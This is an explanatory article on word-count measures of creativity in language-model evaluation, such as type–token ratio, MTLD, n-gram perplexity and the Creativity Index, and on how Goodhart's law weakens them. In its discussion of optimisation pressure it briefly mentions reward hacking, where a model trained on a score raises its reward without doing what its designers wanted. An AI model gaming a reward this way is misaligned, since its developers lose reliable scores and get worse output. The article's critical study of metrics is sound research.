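# Lexical richness as a proxy for creativity in language-model evaluation, and how Goodhart's law applies

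## Creativity, vocabulary and Goodhart's law

Lexical richness refers to how little a text repeats its words and how uncommon those words are. People who evaluate large language models often count words or word sequences in a model's output and treat the count as a sign of creativity. The count is then a proxy for creativity, which is what they want to assess or increase. Goodhart's law, a rule of thumb from monetary economics, holds that a measure tends to become less useful as a measure once people use it as a target. How far the law applies to word counts depends on which count an evaluator uses and what people then do with it.

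### What creativity means

Psychologists usually define a creative product as one that is both novel and appropriate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) notes that they accept this so widely that they call it "the standard definition", although many of their experiments don't state a definition. In a 2012 article on the definition's history, Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger traced it back to the psychologist Morris Stein in 1953. Some writers replace appropriateness with effectiveness, usefulness, value or quality. Appropriateness covers all of these, and means that the product makes sense and suits its context or task.

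Creative writing must be both original and appropriate to its purpose. In a sympathy card, for example, "Thursday is the spleen of every ladder" would confuse a grieving reader, even though probably nobody has written it before. "With deepest sympathy for your loss" suits the occasion but already appears in countless cards.

Close analysis of texts requires splitting appropriateness into two criteria. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked professional writers whether short expressions in passages of fiction made sense on their own and whether they fit the surrounding passage. The expression "he tended at cloud finger" fails the first test, while "Alice felt great" passes it but fails the second if the next sentence begins "Despite being sad, Alice". An expression counted as creative only if a writer found it sensible, fitting and novel.

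The philosopher Margaret Boden adds surprise to the definition, describing creative ideas as new, surprising and valuable in *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010). She distinguishes several kinds of surprise. Some ideas are merely improbable, like an outsider winning a horse race. Others fit a familiar style, but nobody had noticed them before. A few seem impossible until someone changes the rules of the style. Word statistics relate most directly to improbability. Boden also separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. Comparing a text with a huge archive of earlier writing can help assess historical novelty, but only in wording, so an old idea in new words would still count as new.

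Some philosophers reject the value condition, usually by pointing to ingenious murders and frauds. Berys Gaut replies that a creative thing must be good of its kind but need not be good outright. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird answer with the example of an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly (described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). They hold that the device may still be creative, although it is bad even as a torture device. The dispute is less pressing for someone judging a story or an advertisement, who can simply ask whether the text makes sense and does what the task required.

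### Three kinds of word measure

A token is one unit of running text. In most vocabulary research, that unit is a single occurrence of a word, so "The cat saw the dog" has five tokens but only four different words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, so "saw the dog" is a 3-gram. Language models, however, process tokens that are often fragments of words.

Lexical diversity is how little a text repeats its words. Lexical rarity, which researchers on language learning usually call lexical sophistication, is how uncommon those words are in general use. *Exploiting the English Vocabulary Profile for L2 word-level vocabulary assessment with LLMs* (2025) distinguishes the two when assessing learners. It treats diversity as the breadth of a learner's vocabulary, which examiners typically gauge by counting different words. They gauge sophistication by looking up how frequent each word is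 in a reference corpus, a large collection of texts. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) cites the linguist Scott Jarvis's argument that counts of repetition capture only one of the many dimensions that shape how diverse a text seems to readers.

N-gram novelty measures how far a text's word sequences are absent from, or rare in, a large reference collection. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024) introduced the best-known score of this type, the Creativity Index, which estimates how much of a text could be rebuilt by combining snippets that already exist on the web. It is based on the share of the text's words that are not part of any long word sequence found in the collection. A text that is itself in the collection would score zero, so when the researchers score older human writing, they first remove documents that copy or quote it.

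A text can easily score high on one of these measures and low on another. "We left early because it was going to rain" repeats no word, but its words and most of its short sequences are common. "Petrichor, petrichor, petrichor" repeats one rare word, so it has almost no diversity. "The soup forgave the stairs" uses only everyday words, in an order that hardly anyone can have written before. A page copied from *Moby-Dick* would score well on diversity and rarity, but its n-gram novelty would be zero if the collection included the novel.

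Measures of lexical richness concern the forms of words. To measure meaning, researchers use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to words, sentences or texts so that items with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers use the distances between embeddings to compute semantic diversity, the spread of meaning among words, sentences or texts. The Divergent Association Task (DAT), a psychological test, applies the same idea to single words. Test-takers name ten unrelated nouns, and their score is the average distance in meaning between those nouns. The nouns can all be ordinary, so a high DAT score is not evidence of a rare vocabulary.

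### Why evaluators want a count

Creative writing has no answer key. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for comparing language models and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching with a correct answer. Only 13.0% used human ratings, and 17.1% used an LLM judge, a language model that rates or compares texts.

Human ratings are slow and expensive. Saakyan and colleagues paid each writer about $100 for a batch of ten passages, most of them around 400 words long. A batch took two to three hours, and three writers read each one, so each passage cost roughly $30. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, computes lexical diversity for 120 outputs in each of 72 pairings of a model with a type of writing, or 8,640 texts. A laptop can count the words in that many 400-word passages in minutes, while having three experts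 read each one would cost about $260,000 at the same rate.

Readers also disagree about what is creative, whereas a word count gives the same result each time. Saakyan and colleagues call the annotation of creativity "inherently subjective", and their statistical model gives each writer a separate threshold for calling something creative. One reason, according to Boden's essay, is that aesthetic values are hard to put into words, differ between cultures, and change.

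To test whether a count can replace readers' ratings, researchers compare the two on the same texts. They often report a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means that texts with higher counts almost always get higher ratings, a value near 0 means that there is no straight-line relationship, and a negative value means that ratings fall as counts rise. An odds ratio compares the odds of some outcome in two groups. Suppose readers call one ordinary phrase creative for every nine they do not, and two unusual phrases creative for every nine they do not. The odds are 1/9 and 2/9, so the odds ratio is 2. Readers still don't call most of the unusual phrases creative, which is easy to forget when a large odds ratio comes with a small p-value.

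### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

In July 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart contributed a paper on monetary policy, "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", to a conference in Sydney. The Reserve Bank of Australia's bibliography identifies it as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. Central banks had begun to steer inflation indirectly by setting targets for the money supply. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, each country tended to choose the definition of money whose past relationship with national income looked most stable. The account adds that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdown was worst for the quantities the banks had chosen as targets. This led Goodhart to remark that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure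 on it for purposes of control. The same account describes the remark as a humorous aside, based on limited observation and no deeper theory.

The broader wording that most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), about the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was drawing on Keith Hoskin, who had written much the same thing a year earlier. She had examinations in mind, where the more a good result becomes an expectation, the less well the examination distinguishes between candidates. Her sentence reads like a rule without exceptions, whereas Goodhart described a tendency, which is easier to defend.

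The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social statistics in the 1970s, independently of Goodhart according to Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2018). Campbell's law is that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. One of Campbell's examples was a teaching experiment in Texarkana, where contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to particular test items. Another was Soviet industry, where a nail factory would make its largest nails if its quota was set by weight and its smallest if it was set by number. Campbell's law thus predicts damage to the product as well as to the statistic, so a developer who tunes a model for rare words may get worse prose along with a misleading score.

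Surrogation is a related psychological failure. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler coined the term in research on managers, who tend to lose sight of what a measure stands for and treat it as the thing itself. For example, a manager whose job is to satisfy customers comes to believe that the survey score is customer satisfaction. Incentive pay makes surrogation worse, but later experiments found that giving managers a measure can be enough to cause it. Choi and colleagues explain that people substitute an easy question for a related one that is hard to answer. This can happen without any change in the proxy or the target. An evaluator makes the same substitution by reporting that a model has become more creative because its n-gram novelty has risen.

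### A poor proxy, or a good one under pressure

A proxy can fail in two ways that call for different remedies. First, it may be a poor measure from the start. Psychologists treat this as a question of construct validity, which Bean and colleagues define as the degree to which a score supports claims about the thing of interest. Only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed presented any evidence of their benchmark's construct validity.

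In *SlopBench*, every model exceeded the average lexical diversity of the matching human texts, in all 72 comparisons. Text length may account for part of the gap, but the result held for email, where the lengths were closest. The benchmark measures diversity with MTLD, roughly the number of words a text runs before repetition lowers its variety below a set level. Human emails averaged 101.5, and the models ranged from 107.3 to 149.8. Yet Mistral Large, in the middle of the field on diversity, scored 91.2 for repeated openers. A model can therefore combine varied vocabulary with repetitive writing, even if nobody tuned it for MTLD. A measure that tracks creativity among human writers might also fail for language models simply because they produce text differently.

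The other possibility is that a proxy is adequate until someone selects for it, which is Goodhart's law in the strict sense. Campbell thought that achievement tests could be valuable indicators of learning under normal teaching but lost this value when the scores became the goal. The two faults can be distinguished by comparing the measure with readers' judgements. If the measure lacks validity, the correlation will be weak even among ordinary texts that nobody chose for their scores. Under Goodhart's law, the correlation is fairly strong among ordinary texts but shrinks or turns negative among texts that someone has selected or optimised. A better measure would fix the first fault but might only postpone the second, if developers then optimise for the new measure just as hard.

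Goodhart's law can apply well before anyone trains a model on a lexical-richness score. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. The simplest of its four variants requires only accepting everything above a cut-off. Each model's score can be treated as its true creativity plus an error. For a word count, the error includes anything that raises the count without making the text more creative, such as a habit of using archaic words. The top-scoring models will then tend to have high creativity, errors that raise their scores, or both. If creativity and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, a model that scores 20 points above average has an expected creativity only 10 points above average. The ranking is still useful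 because the top model is probably more creative than one picked at random. But the score exaggerates its lead, and both the top score and the error in it tend to grow as more models are compared.

Optimisation pressure is how strongly people select or train outputs, settings or models for a high score. Choosing the top scorer in a ranking applies a little pressure. A developer who generates fifty drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one applies some, and can apply more by adjusting the model's settings until the scores rise. Training with the score as a reward can apply much more, because each round builds on the last. It can also lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the designers wanted to encourage.

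## How lexical richness is calculated

Two phrases that professional writers rated for Saakyan and colleagues serve as worked examples. "Even when you're here, you're not here" comes from a human story, and one writer judged it creative because it conveys the narrator's emotional distance from a partner. GPT-5 wrote "and said the morning blessings in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which a writer marked as not fitting its context. GPT-5's phrase scores higher on most of the measures below. That proves little about the measures, because the researchers presented both phrases as examples where n-gram novelty doesn't match creativity. At seven and twelve words, the phrases are also too short for several of the measures to be reliable.

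### Type–token ratio

Vocabulary researchers call each different word a type. The type–token ratio divides the number of types, U, by the number of tokens, N:

TTR = U / N

The type-token ratio is calculated by splitting a text into words and dividing the number of distinct words (types) by the total number of words (tokens), so it is always above 0 and at most 1. "Even when you're here, you're not here" has 5 types in 7 tokens, a ratio of 0.71. GPT-5's phrase repeats only "the", so it has 11 types in 12 tokens, a ratio of 0.92.

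The ratio depends on what the program treats as a word. Many programs split "you're" into "you" and "'re", which gives the human sentence 6 types in 9 tokens, or 0.67. *Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?* (Labbé, Labbé and Savoy, 2026) uses "I saw a man with a saw" to illustrate another difficulty. The sentence has 7 tokens but 5 types, because "a" appears twice and the verb and the tool share a spelling. Its ratio is 0.71, the same as that of the sentence the writer found creative.

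Writers also repeat words on purpose. The human sentence depends on the second "here" meaning something different from the first, but the repetition lowers its score. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compares human writing, model output and Samuel Beckett's *Lessness*, a short prose work built on repetition. It reports the lowest type–token ratios for *Lessness*, even though short texts normally have high ones.

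The ratio doesn't depend on how common the words are, so replacing "chairs" with "ottomans" would leave it at 0.92. Counting words of six letters or more, a method Labbé and colleagues describe, gives a crude measure of lexical rarity without a reference corpus. The human sentence has none, while GPT-5's phrase has five out of twelve.

### The effect of length

As a text grows, its vocabulary grows too, but its type–token ratio falls. Every additional word increases N, whereas U increases only when the word is new, and new words become scarcer as the text goes on. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) uses an approximation called Heaps' law:

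U ≈ K × N^β

K and β are constants that researchers fit to the text, and β is normally less than 1. Suppose that β is 0.7 and that a story has 250 types in its first 500 words. By 2,000 words it will have about 660 types, so its ratio of types to words will have dropped from 0.50 to 0.33, even if the author's style hasn't changed.

The same thing happens in real speech. In the first US presidential debate of 2024, Donald Trump used 1,184 types in 8,064 tokens, a ratio of 0.147. Labbé and colleagues estimate that he would have used 1,062 types in 6,729 tokens, the length of Joe Biden's speech, which would give a ratio of 0.158. Biden used 1,193 types, more than Trump did in the longer speech, so no correction is needed to see whose vocabulary was richer.

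Language models often write more than people do in response to the same task, which makes raw vocabulary counts misleading. In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, the model texts averaged 249 distinct words (types), 90% more than the 131 in the human texts, but they were also 71% longer. A moving-average type–token ratio, which controls for length by averaging the ratio over short overlapping windows of equal length, was only 12% higher for the models.

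Texts of different lengths can be compared by shortening the longer one, but the result depends on how it is shortened. Labbé and colleagues tested drawing words from it at random. In the debates, random samples contained more types than continuous passages of the same length, by over 10% around the middle of Trump's speech. This is because vocabulary changes with the topic, and a continuous passage covers fewer topics than a random sample. Comparing a random sample of a long text with the whole of a short one therefore favours the long text.

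### Distinct-n

Distinct-n extends the type–token ratio to sequences of n words (n-grams) by dividing the number of different n-grams by the total number. Distinct-1 is the type–token ratio. Jiwei Li and colleagues introduced the score in 2016, when chatbots tended to give the same bland replies, such as "I don't know", to almost everything.

Neither example phrase repeats a pair of words, so both have a distinct-2 of 1. Scores for longer sequences are often close to the maximum even in whole books. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* reports a score of 0.989 for four-word sequences in *The Education of Henry Adams*. Scores this high leave little room to distinguish one varied text from another.

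When researchers calculate distinct-n over a set of outputs, the score also reflects repetition between outputs. A model that writes the same varied story a hundred times would score well on each story but poorly on all hundred together. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) therefore pools a model's answers to many prompts before counting. It also draws 40,000 samples for each n-gram length, so that a model with longer answers isn't penalised. A high pooled score is evidence that the model varies its wording between answers, but little evidence that any one answer is original, since a hundred different clichés would also score well.

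### Expectation-adjusted distinct

Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) to remove the effect of length. Instead of dividing by the number of tokens, EAD divides by the number of types one would expect from random drawing. Imagine drawing N words from a vocabulary of V words, each equally likely every time. The chance that a particular word never comes up is (1 − 1/V)^N, so the expected number of different words is V × [1 − (1 − 1/V)^N]. The score is

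EAD = U / (V × [1 − (1 − 1/V)^N])

With a vocabulary of 50,000, the expected number of types is about 497.5 for 500 tokens and 1,960.5 for 2,000 tokens. These are close to the token counts, so EAD is close to the plain type–token ratio. In the imaginary story above, the type–token ratio falls 34%, from 0.50 to 0.33, and EAD falls 33%, from 0.503 to 0.337.

The correction is so small because EAD adjusts only for the repetitions expected by chance if all words were equally likely. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 500-word text would contain only two or three of these. Real English texts of that length contain hundreds of repetitions, mostly because words like "the" and "of" are so common.

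Shortening Trump's speech to the length of Biden's raises its type–token ratio from 0.147 to 0.158 and its EAD, calculated with a vocabulary of 50,000, from 0.159 to 0.169. The full speech scores 7.0% lower than the shortened one on type–token ratio and 5.8% lower on EAD, so EAD's correction removes less than a fifth of the length effect, even at 8,000 words.

Liu and colleagues had better results because they used much more text. They scored sets of 2,000 sentences and used a vocabulary of 30,522. At ten words per sentence, a set has 20,000 tokens and about 14,700 expected types. Doubling the sentence length doubles the tokens but raises the expected types only to about 22,300. The correction is substantial at that scale, and EAD stayed fairly stable as sentences grew longer in most of their datasets. It still declined on Twitter data, which they attribute to users packing information into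 a limited space.

Crowdworkers were also asked to rate the lexical diversity of replies from ten dialogue systems. EAD's correlation with their ratings was 0.70 on one dataset and 0.60 on another, compared with 0.67 and 0.56 for the original distinct score. The improvement is small for a comparison of ten systems. Because the crowdworkers rated lexical diversity, their ratings are not evidence that EAD tracks creativity.

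Later researchers have applied EAD to much shorter texts. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, call it "length-independent" and use it to score individual short stories, but EAD does depend on length in texts of a few hundred or a few thousand words. *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026) applies EAD to pairs of words within marked spans of text. A 50-word span has 49 pairs, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 the expected number of different pairs is 48.98, so the adjustment barely changes the score.

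The choice of vocabulary size doesn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues say the exact size matters little above about 30,000. This is true for a short text, but only because the divisor is by then nearly equal to the token count. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) takes V from each model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A modern tokenizer can have 128,000 entries, which would make the expected count for 2,000 tokens about 1,984 and the correction even weaker. The paper does score sets of outputs, which suits EAD better. It also averages over sequences of one to five tokens. Far more than 128,000 such sequences are possible, so the score can in principle exceed 1, and the researchers cap it at 1.

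### MTLD

MTLD, the measure of textual lexical diversity that *SlopBench* uses, deals with length by setting a threshold for the type–token ratio, usually 0.72. Philip McCarthy and Scott Jarvis chose that figure in 2010 after calibrating it on fiction and non-fiction. *Reviews Matter* (2018), a study of fan fiction, describes the procedure:

1. Read the text word by word and update the type–token ratio after each word.
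2. When the ratio reaches 0.72 or less, count one factor and start the ratio afresh from the next word.
3. At the end, count any leftover words as a fraction of a factor. The fraction is 0 if none of them repeats and approaches 1 as their ratio approaches 0.72.
4. Divide the number of words in the text by the number of factors.

*PSI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of simulated patients, follows the standard method of repeating the process backwards from the last word and averaging the two results. The average is measured in words, and a higher value means more varied vocabulary.

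In "Even when you're here, you're not here", the ratio stays above 0.72 until the final "here" brings it down to 5/7. The forward and backward passes each give one factor in seven words, so MTLD is 7. GPT-5's phrase never reaches the threshold. Its final ratio of 0.92 counts as about 0.3 of a factor, and 12 words divided by that fraction gives an MTLD of about 40. Much of the gap between the two scores comes from one small word, so it overstates the difference in vocabulary. If GPT-5 had written "embarrassed some chairs", no word would repeat, the number of factors would be zero, and the score would be undefined.

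For this reason, researchers usually set a minimum text length. *PSI-Bench* and *Reviews Matter* both set it at 100 words or tokens, which still left *Reviews Matter* with more than 28 million chapters of fan fiction to score. Above that minimum, MTLD corrects for length far better than EAD.

MTLD detects only local repetition, because it restarts its count of distinct words with each new factor. Pasting the same thousand-word story into a file ten times would reduce the type–token ratio to a tenth of that for a single copy, but would hardly change MTLD.

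### N-gram perplexity

N-gram perplexity uses a reference collection to measure how improbable each word in a text is after the words before it, whereas the measures so far use only the text itself. Saakyan and colleagues calculated it with infini-gram, a search program that counts word sequences of any length in trillions of tokens.

For each word, the program finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs anywhere in the collection. It then calculates how often the next word in the text follows that run:

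P = (occurrences of the run followed by this word) / (occurrences of the run)

If the run occurs 1,000 times and the word follows it in 10 of them, P is 0.01. Perplexity combines the probabilities of all N words:

perplexity = (P₁ × P₂ × … × P_N)^(−1/N)

For three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the words are as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely options. If a word never follows the run in the collection, P is zero and the perplexity is infinite, so a program needs a rule for that case.

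Saakyan and colleagues took the logarithm of each expression's perplexity and standardised it, so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. "Even when you're here, you're not here" scored −2.3, among the lowest values in their data, because people often write "when you're here" and "you're not here". GPT-5's phrase scored 2.37 because people rarely write about whispers embarrassing chairs.

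A word can have a low probability because it is inspired, because it is wrong, or because it is an unusual name, and the formula does not distinguish between these cases. It also averages over the expression, so one brilliant word in a long conventional sentence barely affects the score. The formula also ignores an expression's role in its passage, so a plain sentence that is striking at the right moment in a story scores no higher there than it would elsewhere.

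Researchers also use the name perplexity for a score based on a language model's predictions. Tutone and colleagues, for example, calculate it with Meta's Llama 3. The formula for combining the probabilities is the same, but the probabilities differ. A language model can assign a sentence a high probability because it resembles many others, even if its exact words have never occurred together. Results for one kind of perplexity therefore don't necessarily apply to the other.

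### The Creativity Index

The Creativity Index also uses a reference collection, but it depends only on whether a sequence occurs there, not on how often. *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, by Ximing Lu and colleagues, used RedPajama, a collection of about 900 million English web documents.

The index is built from a quantity called L-uniqueness. For a chosen length L, a word counts as unique if it belongs to no sequence of L or more words that occurs in the collection. L-uniqueness is the share of unique words:

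uniq(L) = (words in no matching sequence of L or more words) / (all words in the text)

With exact matching, it is enough to check sequences of exactly L words. Any longer match that contains the word also contains a match of length L that includes it. The Creativity Index adds the results over a range of lengths from a to b:

Creativity Index = uniq(a) + uniq(a + 1) + … + uniq(b)

Suppose the collection contains "and said the morning blessings" but no other sequence of five or more words from GPT-5's phrase. The match covers five of the twelve words, so uniq(5) is 7/12, or 0.58. No six-word sequence matches, so uniq(6) and all later terms are 1. For lengths 5 to 7, the index is 0.58 + 1 + 1 = 2.58.

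The index is unreliable for very short texts. The sentence "Even when you're here, you're not here" has only seven words, so uniq(8) and all later terms are automatically 1, even if the sentence is an exact copy. Over sequence lengths of 5 to 12 words, which Tutone and colleagues call the standard setting, it would score at least 5 out of 8.

A 400-word text contains about 80,000 word sequences, too many to look up one by one in a huge collection. The DJ Search algorithm finds the longest match that begins at each word and reuses the result when it moves to the next word. If "the cat sat on the mat" is in the collection, "cat sat on the mat" must be there too. The algorithm therefore needs at most two look-ups per word, or 800 for the whole text.

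DJ Search can also look for close paraphrases by comparing the word embeddings of two sequences. This makes the index less dependent on exact wording, but the search still compares short stretches of text rather than whole ideas or plots.

The score also depends on what the collection contains. RedPajama ends two years before GPT-4's training data, and GPT-4 was also trained on private material. Phrases GPT-4 copied from newer or private text would look original. To compare GPT-4 with human writers, Ximing Lu and colleagues had to build a substitute collection from text written by other recent models.

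### How the range changes the result

In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), Li-Chun Lu, Miri Liu and colleagues, who did not invent the index, tested how much the choice of lengths matters. As part of a wider comparison of creativity measures, they scored film plots written by people and by language models against a sample of Dolma, a large public collection of training text, and against the validation portion of the Pile, a similar collection. They averaged L-uniqueness over the range of lengths instead of adding it up, so their scores run from 0 to 1.

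| Sequence lengths | Dolma sample: human | Dolma sample: model | Pile: human | Pile: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 5–7 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 5–9 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 5–11 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

Measured against the Dolma sample, the human plots score 85% higher than the model plots when only five-word sequences are counted. The gap falls to 36% for sequences of five to seven words and to 12% for sequences of five to eleven words. The same plots could therefore produce a headline that people are "85% more creative" or "12% more creative", depending on which lengths are counted.

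The gap narrows because long sequences are nearly always unique. L-uniqueness at lengths 10 and 11, estimated from the averages, is about 1 for both the human and the model plots. Including these lengths therefore adds nearly the same amount to both scores and dilutes the difference at shorter lengths.

Li-Chun Lu and colleagues go too far in calling the difference at lengths 5 to 11 negligible. It is still 0.09, about half the difference at 5 to 7, and the human plots score higher for every range and both collections. Averaging also exaggerates the effect of widening the range. With the terms added up, as in the original index, the human lead over the Dolma sample is 0.57 points for lengths 5 to 7 and 0.63 points for 5 to 11. The ranking of the two groups is therefore fairly robust in this test, but percentage differences mean little unless the researchers also state the range, the collection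 and whether they added or averaged.

Results also depend on what counts as a match. In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, human novel extracts scored 52.2% higher than model extracts with exact matching, and 102.5% higher when close paraphrases also counted. Li-Chun Lu and colleagues couldn't run the original paraphrase search on their data, so they built a version with embeddings from Llama 3. In a small test, this version nearly eliminated the gap, as 30 human plots scored 0.929 and 30 model plots scored 0.921 for lengths 5 to 7.

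### Shuffling the words

A simple test of what these measures capture is to shuffle a text's words. GPT-5's phrase might become "chairs the in embarrassed whisper a blessings that and morning the said". Readers would presumably find this less creative than the original because it no longer makes sense, so its score on a good measure of creativity should be lower.

Shuffling the words does not reliably lower any of these measures. The type–token ratio stays at 11/12, and single-word EAD and measures of lexical rarity also stay the same, because shuffling changes neither the words nor how often each occurs. Distinct-2 tends to rise in a longer text because shuffling breaks up common pairs such as "of the".

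MTLD depends on word order, so shuffling a text could raise or lower its score. Shuffling scatters words that an author had concentrated in one passage, which delays repetition and raises the score. But it can also lower the score by placing two instances of "the" side by side, which English grammar normally prevents.

Scrambling a text's words should raise its score on the measures that use a reference collection. N-gram perplexity rises because each word follows words that seldom precede it. The Creativity Index should rise almost to its maximum, because hardly any scrambled sequence of five words will occur even in a collection of 900 million documents. Apart from chance matches, no text can have a higher Creativity Index than a scrambled version of itself. A page copied from a novel in the collection, for example, would go from zero to a nearly perfect score when scrambled.

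Despite this test, the index can still be useful for texts that already make sense. Its inventors applied it to published writing and the output of fluent models, where scrambled sentences are rare. An untrained language model with random settings might produce highly varied strings of tokens, but Guo and colleagues likewise argue that lexical diversity becomes meaningful only once the text is about as coherent and plausible as human writing.

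## Why vocabulary tracks creativity in people, and how selection breaks the link

Human writing is an easier test for word measures than shuffled text because people rarely scramble their sentences. Students' essays and stories tend to get higher ratings for creative qualities when they repeat fewer words and use less common ones. This link is stronger for style than for plot originality. Much of the link probably comes from causes outside the text, such as how much the writer has read.

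### Evidence from human writing

The best result for the proxy comes from *Idea Generation in Student Writing* (2016). Scott Crossley and colleagues used human ratings of how many ideas college essays contained and how flexible, original and elaborated those ideas were. A formula built from features of the essays' language explained 80% of the variance in these ratings. Higher-rated essays had more unique multiword units, more difficult words and fewer repetitions. Their paragraphs also resembled each other in meaning but not in wording.

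Unique multiword units, difficult words and low repetition closely resemble n-gram novelty, lexical rarity and lexical diversity, so all three measures have some support here. Readers also valued the ideas, since ratings of originality and elaboration explained 33% of the variance in essay quality. But the 80% figure covers idea generation as a whole, including the number of ideas, so the same features might predict originality alone less well.

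The figures for creative writing are lower. Zedelius, Mills and Schooler (2018), in *Beyond subjective judgments*, gave students 20 minutes to write a story about a character who suddenly gains some kind of power. Their first study had 133 psychology students. The second had 128 students from various subjects, about 30% of whom called themselves aspiring writers. Five or six raters scored every story for three qualities, and their average scores were highly reliable:

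- Image is how vividly the writing evokes sights, sounds and sensations.
- Voice is how distinctive the author's style is.
- Originality is how far the plot or basic idea differs from those of other stories.

The researchers then analysed the stories with two programs. Coh-Metrix measures a text's readability and how closely its sentences connect. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) counts words in categories such as feelings or parts of the body. The table shows how much of the variance in ratings each program's measures explained.

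| Quality | Coh-Metrix, study 1 | Coh-Metrix, study 2 | LIWC, study 1 | LIWC, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 25.1% | 36.5% | 37.6% | 39.4% |
| Voice | 40.8% | 24.3% | 45.4% | 31.5% |
| Originality | 11.8% | 17.5% | not significant | not significant |

With five measures and samples of this size, the Coh-Metrix models would explain about 4% of the variance by chance. The results for Image and Voice are far above that, but those for Originality are much weaker. Models using all of LIWC's non-redundant measures at once gave significant results for Image and Voice, but not for Originality in either study.

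Zedelius and colleagues didn't test MTLD or any other standard index of lexical diversity, but one of their Coh-Metrix measures, referential cohesion, comes close. It measures how much sentences share content words, so a story that keeps repeating its main nouns scores high. With the other four measures held constant, a story one standard deviation above average in referential cohesion scored 0.58 standard deviations lower on Voice in the first study and 0.44 lower in the second. The drops were 0.43 and 0.42 for Image, and 0.24 and 0.01 for Originality. Low repetition was therefore associated with vivid and distinctive prose, but not reliably with new plots.

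Rare words also seemed to matter for Voice. Stories with a larger share of words from LIWC's dictionary scored lower on Voice in both studies, and Zedelius and colleagues suggest that very rare words help a writer sound distinctive. That may be right, but misspellings and unusual names can also fall outside the dictionary. The scoring guide for Voice also gave credit for rare, old-fashioned and invented words, as in "the buttermilky fog", so some of the link between vocabulary and Voice comes from the guide itself.

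In published fiction, vocabulary adds even less to predictions based on other features. In *A Data-Oriented Model of Literary Language*, van Cranenburgh and Bod (2017) used a survey in which about 14,000 readers rated recent Dutch-language bestsellers, including translations, on a seven-point scale from "definitely not" to "highly" literary. They trained a statistical model to predict the average ratings of 369 novels from a thousand sentences of each, and tested it on authors whose books it had not been trained on. The full model explained 76.0% of the variance in ratings. They added the features step by step, which shows how little of this came from vocabulary.

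| Features in the model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Sentence length | 16.4% |
| + share of sentences with direct speech | 23.1% |
| + vocabulary richness | 23.5% |
| + compressibility | 24.4% |
| + number of clichés | 30.0% |
| + topics, word pairs and other patterns in the text | 61.2% |
| + genre, translation and author's gender | 76.0% |

The researchers measured vocabulary richness by how many of a novel's words are among the 3,000 most common in a reference corpus, so it reflects lexical rarity. It added only 0.4 percentage points. Compressibility, or how much a computer can shrink the text by exploiting repetition, added 0.9. These increments depend on the order in which the researchers entered the measures. If novels with rarer words also have longer sentences, for example, vocabulary's increment includes only what sentence length leaves unexplained. Vocabulary might have explained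 much more if it had been entered first. Even so, the number of clichés added 5.6 points at a later step, so clichés seem to carry information that rare words don't.

The model's largest errors were mostly literary novels that it rated too low. It underestimated Julian Barnes's *The Sense of an Ending* and Jonathan Franzen's *Freedom* by more than two points each. Van Cranenburgh and Bod examined four of the underestimated novels and found that 84% to 89% of the words in each were among the 3,000 most common, compared with 77% to 85% in four literary novels that the model predicted well. A novel can therefore have a literary reputation without a rare vocabulary. The researchers suggest that some literary novels share a simple, readable style with popular fiction, and that a well-crafted plain sentence may have no obvious feature that a model can detect.

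Literariness is also not the same as creativity. The survey showed readers each novel's author and title, so fame could have influenced their ratings. In *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test* (2020), readers rated short anonymous fragments instead, and their ratings correlated moderately to strongly with the survey's, which is evidence that the survey ratings reflect more than fame. But the researchers warn that predictive models may be detecting genre and the author's gender as well as literary quality, and their readers did not necessarily see striking language as literary.

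Text length can make vocabulary look more important than it is. In *Disentangling the Influences of Creativity and Verbal Fluency on Writing*, Flynn and Allen (2025) asked 70 students to spend ten minutes writing down their passing thoughts and another ten writing a diary entry. The students then had one minute to type as many creative uses for a paperclip as they could, a common test of creative thinking. The number of uses correlated at 0.30 with a diversity index that divides the number of different content words by the square root of the total number of content words. Flynn and Allen conclude that a diverse vocabulary "appears to be a key feature of creativity".

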